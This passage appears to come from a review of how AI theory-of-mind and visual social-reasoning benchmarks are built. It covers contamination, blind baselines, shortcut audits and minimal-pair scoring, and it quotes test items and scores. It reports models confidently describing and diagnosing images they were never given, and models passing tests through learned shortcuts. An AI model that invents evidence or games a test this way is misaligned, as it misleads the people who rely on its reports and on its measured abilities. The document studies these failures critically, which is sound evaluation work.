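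Generating scenes avoids the shortage of new material. To address the problem with the old cards, Wang and colleagues used image generators to make 28 ambiguous scenes and 13 inkblots, which psychologists and art experts then reviewed. The exact pictures are new, but their form may not be, because a generator learns from existing pictures and is asked for something like the original test.

Using models to write the questions creates another risk, because a model may find questions in its own style easier. Grok and Gemini models helped to build *MultivationBench*, and models from those two families scored 5.9 percentage points higher on it than other models did. Chung and colleagues checked whether this lead was larger on the questions that the models had helped to write. The difference was only 0.8 points and could have been chance, so the two families may simply be stronger. The researchers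 don't claim to have ruled out the risk.

Renaming the characters is the easiest measure but also the weakest. If Sally becomes Priya and the marble becomes a key, a search for matching text won't find the story, and the change may interfere with word-for-word recall, but the result is still a paraphrase. Writing stories from scratch is better. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes how a research assistant wrote forty false-belief tasks for Kosinski without knowing what he expected to find. A model is very unlikely to have recalled those particular stories. But testing with new stories of the usual kind can't reveal the weakness that Ullman's altered stories exposed.

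### Practice on the same kind of task

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much practice of this sort can raise a model's score. They split MuSR, a test made up of reasoning problems told as stories, into two halves of 125 items. They trained Olmo 3 on one half, with worked answers from a stronger model, and then tested it on both. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the one it had not seen. Training on reworded versions of the items gave similar gains.

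After training, the model scored 20 points higher on the unseen half of the test. It had never encountered those items, so a detector that looks for memorised items would find nothing there. The improvement seemed narrow, since the model did no better on another set of detective stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. Training on texts about similar subjects that were not versions of the test items made almost no difference, so familiarity with the topic can't explain the gain.

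Even a small share of reworded test problems in the training data can raise a model's scores. A search of Olmo 3's data led to an estimate that about 4 training items in 10,000 duplicate some test item in substance. Adding reworded MuSR problems at that rate raised scores on unseen problems by 10 or 11 points in Olmo 3 and two generations of Qwen models.

These figures may not apply directly to social tests. The model scored only slightly above chance on the other detective stories, 28% compared with about 24% for guessing, so that comparison might have missed a real improvement. The effect also varied between tests. On the logic puzzles, training on exact copies of half the test raised scores on the other half by 6.5 points. The researchers also found many duplicates of programming problems but none of MuSR in the part of the training data they searched.

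False-belief stories are probably more common than MuSR problems. OpenToM alone contains 7,000 story scenarios, and psychologists have been publishing variations on Sally and Anne since 1985. A developer who trained on such collections could raise a model's score on a new, private false-belief test even if none of its items had leaked. The model really could solve those items, but we would not know from the score whether it could work out what someone believes in a situation that no test-writer had thought of.

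Defenders of the models can fairly reply that people practise too. Children hear stories about mistaken characters and play hiding games, and nobody calls this contamination. But children also deal with ignorance and error in situations that look nothing like the Sally-Anne task, so the comparison depends on whether a model's practice carries over in the same way. Researchers can test this by training a model on examples of one kind of mistake, such as not seeing an object being moved, and testing it on another, such as misreading a gesture.

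With an open model such as Olmo 3, researchers could run an even more direct experiment by removing false-belief stories from the training data, training the model again, and seeing which of its social abilities remained. They would have to find paraphrases as well as copies, and training a model twice is expensive, but the experiment would remove much of the guesswork about what the model had seen.

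## Whether the answer comes from the picture or the words

A model may be able to answer a test question without the picture, even if the question was not in its training data. If a question asks why a man at a graveside is crying, the words alone suggest grief. The usual control is the blind baseline, a model's score with the picture or video withheld. The conclusions researchers can draw from it depend on what they tell the model about the missing picture and how they compare the blind score with the score when the picture or video is included.

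### Describing pictures that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models 200 questions about pictures without attaching them. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were among the best available in late 2025. They could have replied that no image had arrived, but on average they described one without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and, for another question, counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

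Asadi and colleagues call this the mirage effect. Testers often tell a model to base its statements on the visual evidence, and this kind of instruction raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

Models invent some findings more often than others. Gemini 3 Pro was asked to diagnose brain scans, chest X-rays, heart traces, tissue slides and skin photographs that it had not been given, 200 times for each kind. It named an illness more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. A language prior could produce this pattern, since people write more about moles that turn out to be dangerous than about harmless ones. In social tests, therefore, a convincing account of someone's worried expression is no evidence that the model has seen a face.

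### How much of a score remains

The same researchers gave six widely used picture and video tests to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro), with and without the images. For each model and test they calculated a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests towards the top of that range.

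These figures make blind performance look better than it is, because they take no account of chance. Suppose a test has four options, so that guessing gets 25%, and a model scores 45% without the pictures and 60% with them. The ratio is 45/60 = 0.75. But the model could have got 25 points of either score by guessing, so the share of its above-chance performance that remains is:

(45 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 20/35 ≈ 0.57

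The distortion is worse when there are fewer answer options. One of the six tests consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 80% with the images and 50% by guessing without them would have a ratio of 0.63, even though it retained none of its above-chance accuracy.

For three of the tests, Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions some of the models answered correctly without images, which is enough to make the correction.

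| Test (score from guessing) | Model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Share above chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, microscopy (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, microscopy (20%) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, medicine (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, medicine (20%) | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
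| MMMU-Pro, academic subjects (25%) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, academic subjects (25%) | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Asadi and colleagues state that every model, on every test, scored more without the images than it gained from having them, but by these counts Gemini 3 Pro is an exception on the microscopy and medical tests. Still, every score without the images is well above chance, and GPT-5.1 scored about half as high without them as with them.

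Recall may explain part of this. Gemini 3 Pro's blind scores on the microscopy and medical tests rose when the instructions named the test, which suggests that it had learned something about those tests in training. But a model can also do well blind on questions it can't have memorised. Asadi and colleagues took a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters, released about nine months before the chest X-ray test ReXVQA, and trained it on 100,000 of the test's practice questions with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and scored over 10% higher than radiologists did on average.

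The model had learned what right answers on this test tend to look like, not how to read X-rays. The radiologists had no reason to study those patterns. The result is an extreme case of the practice effect that Spiesberger and colleagues measured, and it is better evidence that the test is flawed than that the radiologists lack skill. It doesn't show that the larger models used the same clues.

### Telling the model to guess

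To find questions that can be answered without the picture, test-writers often tell a model that the picture is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the picture out and saying nothing. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three tests when they told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 of the 30 subjects and worse in five.

One proposed explanation for the lower scores when a model is told to guess is that it ignores hidden patterns in the test that it would use if it assumed an image was present. This is inferred from the scores, and a more ordinary explanation is that a model told to guess makes less effort. In either case, a baseline measured without images may be too low if the model is told to guess, so researchers need to report exactly what they told it.

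### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. Researchers first run the test without images on every model they want to compare. They delete each question that any model answered correctly, then compare the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. They can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions and delete any remaining questions it can answer.

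With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the filter removed 74–77% of the questions on each of the three tests. After filtering, GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro, from 65.5% to 41.1% on the medical test, and from 61.5% to 15.4% on the microscopy test.

The last figure is below the 20% expected from random guessing, and the filter is a likely cause. It keeps only questions that all three models got wrong without the picture, and on many of these the words probably point to a wrong answer. A model that relies partly on the words can therefore do worse than chance even if it also uses the picture.

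B-Clean must also delete many good questions. If three models guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). Real models' guesses overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but lucky guesses could still account for a large share of the deletions.

Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores have no absolute meaning, that they can't be compared with those of models left out of the filtering, and that some compromised questions may remain. They also point out that the models' ranking changed on two of the three tests. But only second and third place swapped, and the margins were about five and ten questions, so the changes could easily be due to chance.

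These tests cover academic subjects, general video and medicine, not social inference, and some of the medical questions come with a written description of the case. So the percentages don't measure how much of a social test a model could answer blind. Measuring that requires blind baselines on social tests.

### Dividing the evidence between text and video

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a test in which some questions need both text and video. Its 134 videos show a simulated person looking for everyday objects in an apartment. Each of its 600 questions has two possible answers about the person's goal or belief. The text lists what is in the apartment and what the person does, while the video shows what they walk past and where they are heading.

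In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass on a kitchen table and keeps searching. The question is whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. The video shows that she could see the glass and left it there. According to the text, there is a cupcake in the microwave, which she may be about to check, and none in the cabinets. The cupcake is therefore the better answer.

| Percentage correct (guessing gets 50%) | Text and video | Text only | Video only |
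|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 82.5 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4V (GPT-4 for text only) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 76.7 | 70.5 | 61.2 |

BIP-ALM is a system that Jin and colleagues built to do inverse planning explicitly. It turns the text and video into lists of facts and actions, then uses a language model to estimate how likely each action would be if each answer were true. Leaving aside how the person's beliefs change along the way, the comparison for Emily is:

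odds of cupcake over glass = [P(action 1 given cupcake) × P(action 2 given cupcake) × …] / [P(action 1 given glass) × P(action 2 given glass) × …]

Someone who wants a wine glass is unlikely to walk past one, so that step alone moves the odds towards the cupcake.

The scores for people and for BIP-ALM show that the text and the video each contain useful evidence, and that together they contain more than either alone. We can't determine from GPT-4V's scores whether it used the video, because removing the video wouldn't be expected to lower the score of a model that already performs no better than chance.

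GPT-4V's average combines very high and very low scores. Some questions are about a person who is about to open a container, and ask whether they think the object they want is inside. GPT-4V got 94% right when the object was there and 13% when it wasn't. GPT-4 got 97% and 12% from the text alone. Both models seem to have answered with the object's real location, which the text supplied, instead of the person's belief. People did equally well on these questions with or without the video, but on questions about a longer search they got 81% with text alone, 86% with video alone and 100% with both.

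Shi, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *MuMA-ToM*, objected that the text and the video in *MMToM-QA* each covered every aspect of the activity, which makes it hard to tell whether a model got its information from the text or the video. Their own test has 225 scenes of two people interacting, in which the text and video cover different parts of the event. In one scene, Kevin asks where a magazine might be, and Jessica tells him that she found one in the bedroom cabinet. The text contains this conversation, but only the video shows that he finds no magazine there. The model must then judge whether Jessica, assuming she knew what was in the cabinet, was trying to help Kevin, trying to hinder him or indifferent. The correct answer is that she was trying to hinder him, which is impossible to tell without the video.

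| Percentage correct (guessing gets 33%) | Where someone thinks an object is | Whether they mean to help or hinder | What they think the other person wants | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 | 52.8 |
| LIMP | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |

LIMP extends BIP-ALM's approach to two people and uses GPT-4o to judge how likely each action or remark would be. It did much better than GPT-4o alone. Shi and colleagues report no text-only or video-only scores for people or models. In the closest test, GPT-4o received a correct account of the actions and scored 53.2%, less than three points above its normal result, so failing to see what happened was not its main difficulty.

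A blind baseline would have been worthwhile, because two of the three example questions in the paper don't need the video. In one, John asks where the beer is, and Mary says it is on the coffee table. The model must then say where Mary is least likely to have thought the beer was if she has been trying to hinder John. Someone who wants to mislead him would name a place where she thinks the beer is not, so the answer is the coffee table, whatever happens in the video. LLaVA scored high on this kind of question and near chance on whether someone meant to help, as we would expect if many of the questions can be answered this way.

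The other example can be answered without even the text, because only one option is coherent. Sarah moves a book that David has left on a desk. In one option, she thinks he wants it on the desk and moves it to help him. In another, she thinks he wants it on the coffee table and puts it there to hinder him. In the third, which is the right answer, she thinks he wants it on the coffee table and puts it there to help him.

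### When the words are enough

Answering the question about Mary from the text still counts as theory of mind, because it means working out what she believed from what she said and wanted. The same applies to the *CoMMET* stories that are complete without their pictures, on which Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well with and without the pictures. If a text describes the events, a high text-only score shows that the picture wasn't necessary, but the model may still have inferred the characters' mental states.

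The question about David's book is different because a reader can find the answer by comparing the options, without knowing what happened. So researchers should test a model with the question and options alone, and also with the text but no picture. A high score with only the question and options counts against the test, while a high score without the picture only limits what researchers can learn from the test about reading people from sight.

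Some test-writers check by hand whether the picture is needed. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GroupToM-Bench*, combine a group's conversation with one generated image of the people talking. They had reviewers flag scenes in which the image added nothing to the inference, then revise or discard them. They concede that a model can still answer some questions from the text alone.

### Using the blind baseline to choose questions

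Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) used the blind baseline to filter questions while building *EgoToM*. The videos come from cameras that people wore during everyday activities, and the questions ask what the wearer wants, believes or will do next. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the right answers from written narrations that included what happened afterwards, and the wrong answers from the narrations up to the moment in question.

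They then gave each question to GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B three times, without the video or the narration and with the options in a different order each time. They dropped any question that either model answered correctly all three times. This guards against luck better than B-Clean does, since a model guessing at random among four options would be right all three times on fewer than 2% of questions.

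This step started with about 6,400 clips and left 1,700 questions about goals, 1,200 about beliefs and 3,900 about actions. If each clip began with one question of each kind, the two models could answer roughly four in five of the belief questions from the wording alone. Some easy questions may also have remained, because the prompt told the models to give their best guess even without enough information, and Asadi and colleagues found that a similar instruction lowers blind scores. A further check by hand left 1,039 questions.

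On the filtered test, most models identified more than 80% of goals when given enough context, while people got close to 90%. On beliefs and actions, the best models got a little over 50%, while people got 70% and 77% respectively. The human figures come from four colleagues who answered 225 of the questions. The filter may also have widened the gap between models and people. Li and colleagues removed the questions whose wording led GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B to the right answer, then included both models in the test, but they did nothing similar for people.

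*EgoToM* also compares models given written narrations with models given video frames. With very little context, a few frames were more useful than a few lines of text. In one clip the wearer reaches for a pair of scissors, but the narration doesn't mention it, so models that had only the text struggled. With more context, models gained more from extra narration than from extra video, partly because they received the same number of frames however long the clip was. *Video-Only ToM* cites *EgoToM* as a case where scores drop significantly when models have only the video. That overstates the result, since Li and colleagues found that models given frames could be comparably accurate to those given narrations.

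### Blind baselines for current models

All of those social results come from older models. The clearest blind baseline for a current model comes from the test by Guo and colleagues. Without the pictures, GPT-6 Astra, a leading model of late 2026, kept only about a tenth of its score on the social questions. The answers were free-form, so the scores need little correction for chance. Over the whole test, Astra passed only 4 of 522 questions on all three blind attempts. Most of its passes were on questions with two possible answers, where it chose one and invented details about the unseen picture to support it.

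Hu and colleagues withheld the speech and the video separately in *PsycheMME*, the test of social video from the same month. The comparison covers only two small open models, not the leading ones.

| Overall score | Qwen3.5-9B | MiniCPM-V4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| With a transcript of the speech | 67.0% | 60.1% |
| With the video but no speech | 73.4% | 65.7% |
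| With everything | 76.5% | 69.7% |

The video helped both models more than the transcript did, but both got most of their score when given neither. The questions come in several formats, so no single chance level applies, and it is hard to calculate what share of the models' above-chance performance remained without the video and transcript.

Hu and colleagues also calculate a stricter score that gives less credit for a right answer if the explanation doesn't fit a list of cues from the video. Qwen3.5-9B scored 57.1% on this measure with only the question and options, and 66.5% with the full input. The wording of the question and options must therefore reveal enough about the scene for a model to write a plausible account of evidence it never received. This weakens the argument that leading models' explanations show they used the cues in the video.

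Models sometimes do about as well without the picture, or even better. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested two models of about 8 billion parameters, InternVL and MiniCPM, on a signalling task with the scene replaced by a blank image. One of the main scores hardly changed for either model. When the two agents were cooperating, InternVL's signals pointed to the reward more accurately without the picture.

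### What a drop in the score proves

GPT-6 Astra's steep drop without the pictures proves that it needs them to answer the social questions, but not that it infers anyone's state of mind from them. A model using the rule that people want whatever they are looking at would also fail without the pictures, because it couldn't detect where they were looking. So would a model that recognised a familiar photograph and recalled its caption.

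The absence of a drop is also ambiguous, because a model that can answer from the words alone may still use the picture when it has one. To find out which source a model relies on, researchers have to make the picture and the words disagree, as Park and colleagues did by changing the speed-limit sign in a photograph.

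## Answering by rule, and tests that change one fact

A model may need the picture to answer a question but use it only to apply a simple rule, such as naming the place where an object started out. On standard false-belief items, that rule is always right. Researchers can check a test for such rules before using it, or change one fact in each item so that the same rule gives the wrong answer.

### Searching a test for rules

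An odd result prompted the investigation in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had trained a model on Hi-ToM, a set of written stories with questions about nested beliefs, such as where Nathan thinks that Emma thinks that Jack thinks the beans are. The trained model got 89.5% right when a question involved one or two people and more than 95% when it involved three or four, although each extra person should make a question harder. Its written reasoning was also muddled. In one answer, it worked out what Jack had seen but left out Nathan and Emma.

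The reason, found by a manual check, is that the answer is nearly always where the object was when the outermost person in the question, here Nathan, left the scene. Following this rule gives the right answer to 95% of Hi-ToM questions, and to 99% of those with three or four people.

The group then built an audit to look for such rules in other tests. A language model reads a small sample of questions with their answers and suggests rules that might produce those answers. The researchers turn each rule, h, into a short program that does no learning, and run it on a separate set of questions, D:

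A(h) = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[h(x) = y]

Here x is a question and y its right answer. The term 1[…] is 1 when the rule gives the right answer and 0 when it doesn't, so A(h) is the rule's accuracy. The baseline, A₀, is the score from guessing among the options or from always giving the commonest answer, whichever is higher. A test fails if some rule satisfies

A(h) − A₀ ≥ 0.2

and the lead is too large to put down to chance. If a test has two equally common answers, a rule has to get at least 70% right.

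The second part of the audit looks for hints in the wording. For each surface feature Z, such as an option's length or its overlap with the story, the researchers calculate how much the feature reveals about whether the option is correct, Y:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y))]

This quantity, called mutual information, is 0 if the feature provides no information about the answer. Dividing it by the entropy of Y, a measure of how uncertain the answer is before the feature is known, gives a score from 0 to 1. A test fails if the average score over all features is 0.15 or more. A single feature would score about 0.15 if, for example, the longer of two options were right 72% of the time, which is a fairly strong hint. Averaging makes this check lenient, however. If one feature predicted every answer and six others were useless, the average would be only 0.14, and the test would pass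 unless the first check caught the problem.

Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM, all text-only, failed the audit. OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM passed. On the tests that failed, the rules scored over ten points higher than GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model.

Some of the rules do work without any reasoning about what the characters believe or know. In ExploreToM, 58% of the questions are about which room something is in, and naming the only room the story mentions or stresses is right 98% of the time. For the other questions, naming the container mentioned last is right 72% of the time. Together the two rules answer 87% of the questions correctly. FANToM's questions are about whether a named person knows something, and answering "yes" whenever the name appears in a short excerpt of the conversation is right 85% of the time.

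Other rules are hardly shortcuts. One ToMi rule is to name the object's last location when the question asks where it "really" is, and another is to name its first location when the question asks where it was at the beginning. Both are correct ways to answer. Baron-Cohen and colleagues asked the same questions about Sally's marble as controls, because they can be answered without thinking about beliefs. Zhong and colleagues report that these two rules reach 75% on ToMi, but that score is little evidence about its belief questions. Even the Hi-ToM rule is close to sound reasoning when only one person is involved, since people usually believe that a thing is still where it was when they left. It becomes a shortcut when the question involves three people and the rule ignores two of them.

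### Training on tests with and without easy rules

Models may not learn an easy rule just because one exists. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained two small text models from the Qwen2.5 family (2024) on ExploreToM, then tested them on held-out ExploreToM questions and on Hi-ToM. They trained one version of each model to give the right answer directly, and another to write out its reasoning first, with a reward when the final answer was right.

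| Model and training | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 49.5% | 38.5% |
| Trained on answers | 96.4% | 32.5% |
| Rewarded for reasoning to the answer | 93.2% | 31.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Trained on answers | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Rewarded for reasoning to the answer | 94.3% | 35.3% |

Training raised every score on ExploreToM to about 95% and lowered every score on Hi-ToM. The smaller model did about as well as the larger one, which makes sense if both had learned a few easy rules. An AI judge's rating of the logic of the written reasoning also fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10 after training.

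Hi-ToM is an odd test of whether an ability carries over, because it also failed the audit. But a test that can be solved with an easy rule can still have correct answers, so a model that had learned to follow people's beliefs should have improved on it.

The group repeated the training on the tests that had passed, using 7-billion-parameter models (for the last three rows, one that also takes images).

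| Test | Before training | Trained on answers | Rewarded for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM (stories) | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| ToMATO (conversations) | 67.5% | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| MMToM-QA, text only | 39.4% | 73.0% | 78.5% |
| MMToM-QA, text and video | 45.0% | 74.3% | 83.3% |
| MuMA-ToM (text and video) | 43.3% | 75.2% | 81.1% |

Rewarding the reasoning always worked better than training on answers. On OpenToM, both methods reached 95% on questions about one character's point of view, but rewarding the reasoning scored ten points higher on questions about what one character thinks another believes.

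Most of the gain was limited to the test the model had trained on. Training with rewarded reasoning on OpenToM raised the OpenToM score by 43 points but the ToMATO score by only 3, to 70.4%. Training on OpenToM answers lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8%. Some loss is expected because the two tests differ in format, but these results look more like the narrow practice effect that Spiesberger and colleagues found than a general grasp of other minds.

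### What "shortcut-free" leaves open

Zhong and colleagues call the tests that passed "shortcut-free". On one of them, MMToM-QA, in which a simulated person searches an apartment, their trained model got 78.5% right without the video and 83.3% with it. These scores come from the fifth of the test's 600 questions that they held back, so the difference is about six questions and could be chance. A test can evidently count as shortcut-free even when a model can answer most of its questions without the video.

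That isn't necessarily a fault, since people also did well with only the text. The templates are a bigger problem. Jin and colleagues generated the questions from seven of them, and in several the right answer follows from the template. If the question is about a container that the person is about to open, the right answer is always that they think the object they want is inside. If it is about a container they walked past without checking, the right answer is always that they think it isn't there. These two rules cover all 300 questions about beliefs. Another 75 questions state that the person doesn't think a certain object is in the container ahead, then ask which of two objects they want. The right answer is always the other one. A program that applied these rules and guessed on the remaining 225 questions would score

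(300 + 75 + 225/2) / 600 ≈ 81%

This is 31 points above chance, well over the audit's limit, and close to what the trained model achieved. Zhong and colleagues give only the trained model's overall score, so it is unclear whether the model learned these rules.

It is also unclear whether they should count as shortcuts. Someone who opens a cupboard usually does think that the thing they want may be inside, and we would give a child credit for saying so. If the person were opening the cupboard to put a cup away, only a model that understood the action would change its answer. The audit can't distinguish understanding from a learned template because it only measures how often a rule is right on the existing items. Zhong and colleagues accept that it may have missed some shortcuts.

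Jin and colleagues had tried to prevent this problem by supplying 1,000 other videos for training but no example questions, so that a model would have to learn how people behave rather than how the questions work. Zhong and colleagues trained a model on the questions themselves. They also tested it in five new settings, including a medieval castle and outer space, where it averaged 81%. The model is therefore unlikely to have just memorised the apartments, but it could still have relied on the templates if the new questions followed them too.

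### Scoring in pairs

Minimal pairs, which differ in one fact, can show whether a model's answer changes when a rule stops applying. For example, a woman has a false belief about where her cup is if a man moves it while she is out of the kitchen, but a true one if she stays and watches.

A rule that always names the object's first place gets every false-belief item right and every true-belief item wrong. Its average is 50%, the same as for coin flipping. If a model gets credit only when it answers both items in a pair correctly, the rule scores 0% and coin flipping averages 25%.

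| Way of answering | True belief | False belief | Average | Complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the first place | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always name the present place | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Infer from what she saw | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that guesses at random gets both scenes right in about a quarter of the pairs, because two independent guesses are both right with probability ½ × ½. So a model that gets both right in fewer than a quarter of the pairs isn't guessing at random, and is probably giving the same answer to both scenes.

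This happened in a grid-world test in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o got 100% of the false-belief items right but only 6.2% of the true-belief items, and therefore only 6.2% of the pairs. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a small open model, seemed to be guessing, with 42.8% and 53.2% on the two types of item, but it got both items right in only 0.8% of the pairs.

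When researchers publish only the two separate scores, readers can still work out limits for the pairs. If a model gets a share a of one kind of item right and a share b of the other, then

a + b − 1 ≤ complete pairs ≤ the smaller of a and b

If a model answers a share a of the original stories and a share b of the altered ones correctly, it must answer both versions correctly in at least a + b − 1 of the pairs (or 0 if a + b is less than 1). Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 change a decisive word in each story, for example "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer changed too. On OpenToM, the model trained on answers fell from 83.1% on the original stories to 66.0% on the altered ones, while the model rewarded for reasoning fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. The first must have answered both versions correctly in at least 49% of pairs, and the second in at least 70%, so the second model's answers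 clearly depended on the decisive word in most stories. Zhong and colleagues could have counted these pairs directly, but they give only a lower limit of this kind.

### A lever, a gate and who can see it

*CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) uses matched scenes to test action as well as belief. In each scene, a traveller has to pass through two gates on a grid. Two helpers each hold a lever that keeps one gate open, and a helper should let go after seeing the traveller cross. The scenes in a pair differ only in the position of one helper's lever, which is either within five squares of the gate, where the helper can see the crossing, or further away, where the helper can't. Some pairs also have a version in which the traveller stops short of crossing, which a model would get wrong if it always answered that the helper had seen the crossing.

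The researchers gave four to eight frames of each scene to four small open models, three from 2024 and Google's Gemma 4 from 2026. The table shows the results for the first helper.

| Question and model | Traveller crosses, helper near | Traveller crosses, helper far | Traveller stops, helper near | Traveller stops, helper far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the helper see the crossing?** | yes | no | no | no |
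| Qwen2-VL | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL2.5 | 84% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 100% | 0% | 57% | 52% |
| **Can the helper tell whether it happened?** | yes | no | yes | no |
| Qwen2-VL | 100% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| InternVL2.5 | 99% | 89% | 0% | 93% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 89% | 51% | 48% | 52% |
| **Should the helper let go?** | yes | no | no | no |
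| All four models | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When asked what the helper sees, every model answered that the far helper saw the crossing. This is an egocentric error, since the model is shown the crossing and answers as if the helper could see it too. No model got both scenes right in any pair in which the traveller crossed. The results were less extreme with the second helper. Qwen2-VL got all the near scenes and half the far ones right, so it must have got both scenes right in half the pairs.

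The models did better when asked whether the helper could tell what had happened. Qwen2-VL and Gemma 4 completed every pair in which the traveller crossed. They were much less accurate when the traveller stopped short and the helper was near. But the traveller stops three squares before the gate, where the helper may not be able to see it in some scenes. "No" would then be a fair answer.

When asked what the helper should do, all four models answered "keep holding" in every scene. This answer is correct in three of the four columns and scores about 65% overall, but it never gets both scenes right in a pair in which the traveller crosses.

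Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models represent what the helper believes but don't use it when choosing an action. The answers to the first question don't support this very well, because the models got the far helper wrong. The contrast between the second and third questions is better evidence. Qwen2-VL and Gemma 4 could tell that the near helper knew the traveller was through and the far one didn't, but they still advised both to hold on.

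A model that is unsure what it has seen might sensibly say "hold" out of caution, because letting go too early traps the traveller, while holding on too long only wastes time. The researchers tried twelve versions of the prompt, including some that spelled out these consequences, one that stated when to let go, and some with worked examples. Only five of the 192 results met their threshold of more than 50% on both the near and the far scenes. Even those five may not mean much, because a model that scored 51% on each could have answered both scenes correctly in as few as 2% of the pairs.

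They also pushed the models' internal activity both ways along a direction that a probe had linked to whether the helper saw the crossing. Pushing one way and then the other changed the answer about seeing in 15–41% of scenes, depending on the model, but changed the answer about letting go in at most 6%. This fits their conclusion, though an answer that never varied to begin with may just be hard to change. A larger Qwen2.5-VL model, with 32 billion parameters, also told the first helper to hold every time. No people took the test, so we don't know how many would have let go.

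### What would have happened otherwise

A video normally shows only one course of events, so it can't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. *SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a video game, *Detroit: Become Human*, in which the player's choices lead to different scenes and flowcharts map the possible paths. The test has 532 questions, each with six possible answers, about clips that typically last a minute or two.

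In one game scene, a negotiator on a rooftop can send a police helicopter away or refuse to. The clip shows him sending it away, and the model has to say what would have happened if he had refused. In the recorded alternative, the helicopter stays and puts the other character under more psychological pressure. GPT-4o instead chose an answer about the downwash from the rotor blades, which might worry a real police team but has no effect in the game.

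| Percentage correct (guessing gets 17%) | What someone intends | What someone feels | What earlier event caused this | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93 | 91 | 86 | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 84 | 70 | 71 | 62 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 85 | 77 | 56 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 82 | 73 | 59 | 56 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B (2025) | 73 | 62 | 38 | 36 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that models handle basic social understanding fairly well but struggle with causes and alternatives. This holds for most of the eight models they tested, but not clearly for the strongest, Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 73% on questions about intentions, feelings and likely behaviour, and 68% on those about causes and alternatives, a difference that could be due to chance. It scored 62% on questions about what would have happened otherwise, but there were only 50 of these, so its true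 score could be anywhere from about 48% to 74%.

The models also received different input. Gemini watched the clips with sound, while GPT-4o and Claude got 32 silent frames. Huang and colleagues try to avoid this problem by comparing each model only with itself. But when they removed the sound for Gemini, its overall score fell by about 6 points, with the largest drops on questions about causes and feelings. GPT-4o may therefore have done poorly on causes partly because it couldn't hear the dialogue.

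The game is well known, and online walkthroughs describe its alternative scenes. A model that remembered one could answer without reasoning about what people would do. To make this harder, Huang and colleagues replaced the game's names using a dictionary of 155 rules, so that Connor became "Agent Alpha" and Detroit became "Megacity-7". The replacement applies only to the text, so a model could still easily recognise the game from the characters' faces or, if it receives audio, from the original soundtrack. There is no comparison with the original names to show whether the change made a difference.

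Removing the sound is also the only ablation they report, so there is no blind baseline. For about a fifth of the questions, the game shows the relevant evidence on screen, for example as an arrow when a relationship improves. A model could read the arrow instead of working out how the characters felt about each other.

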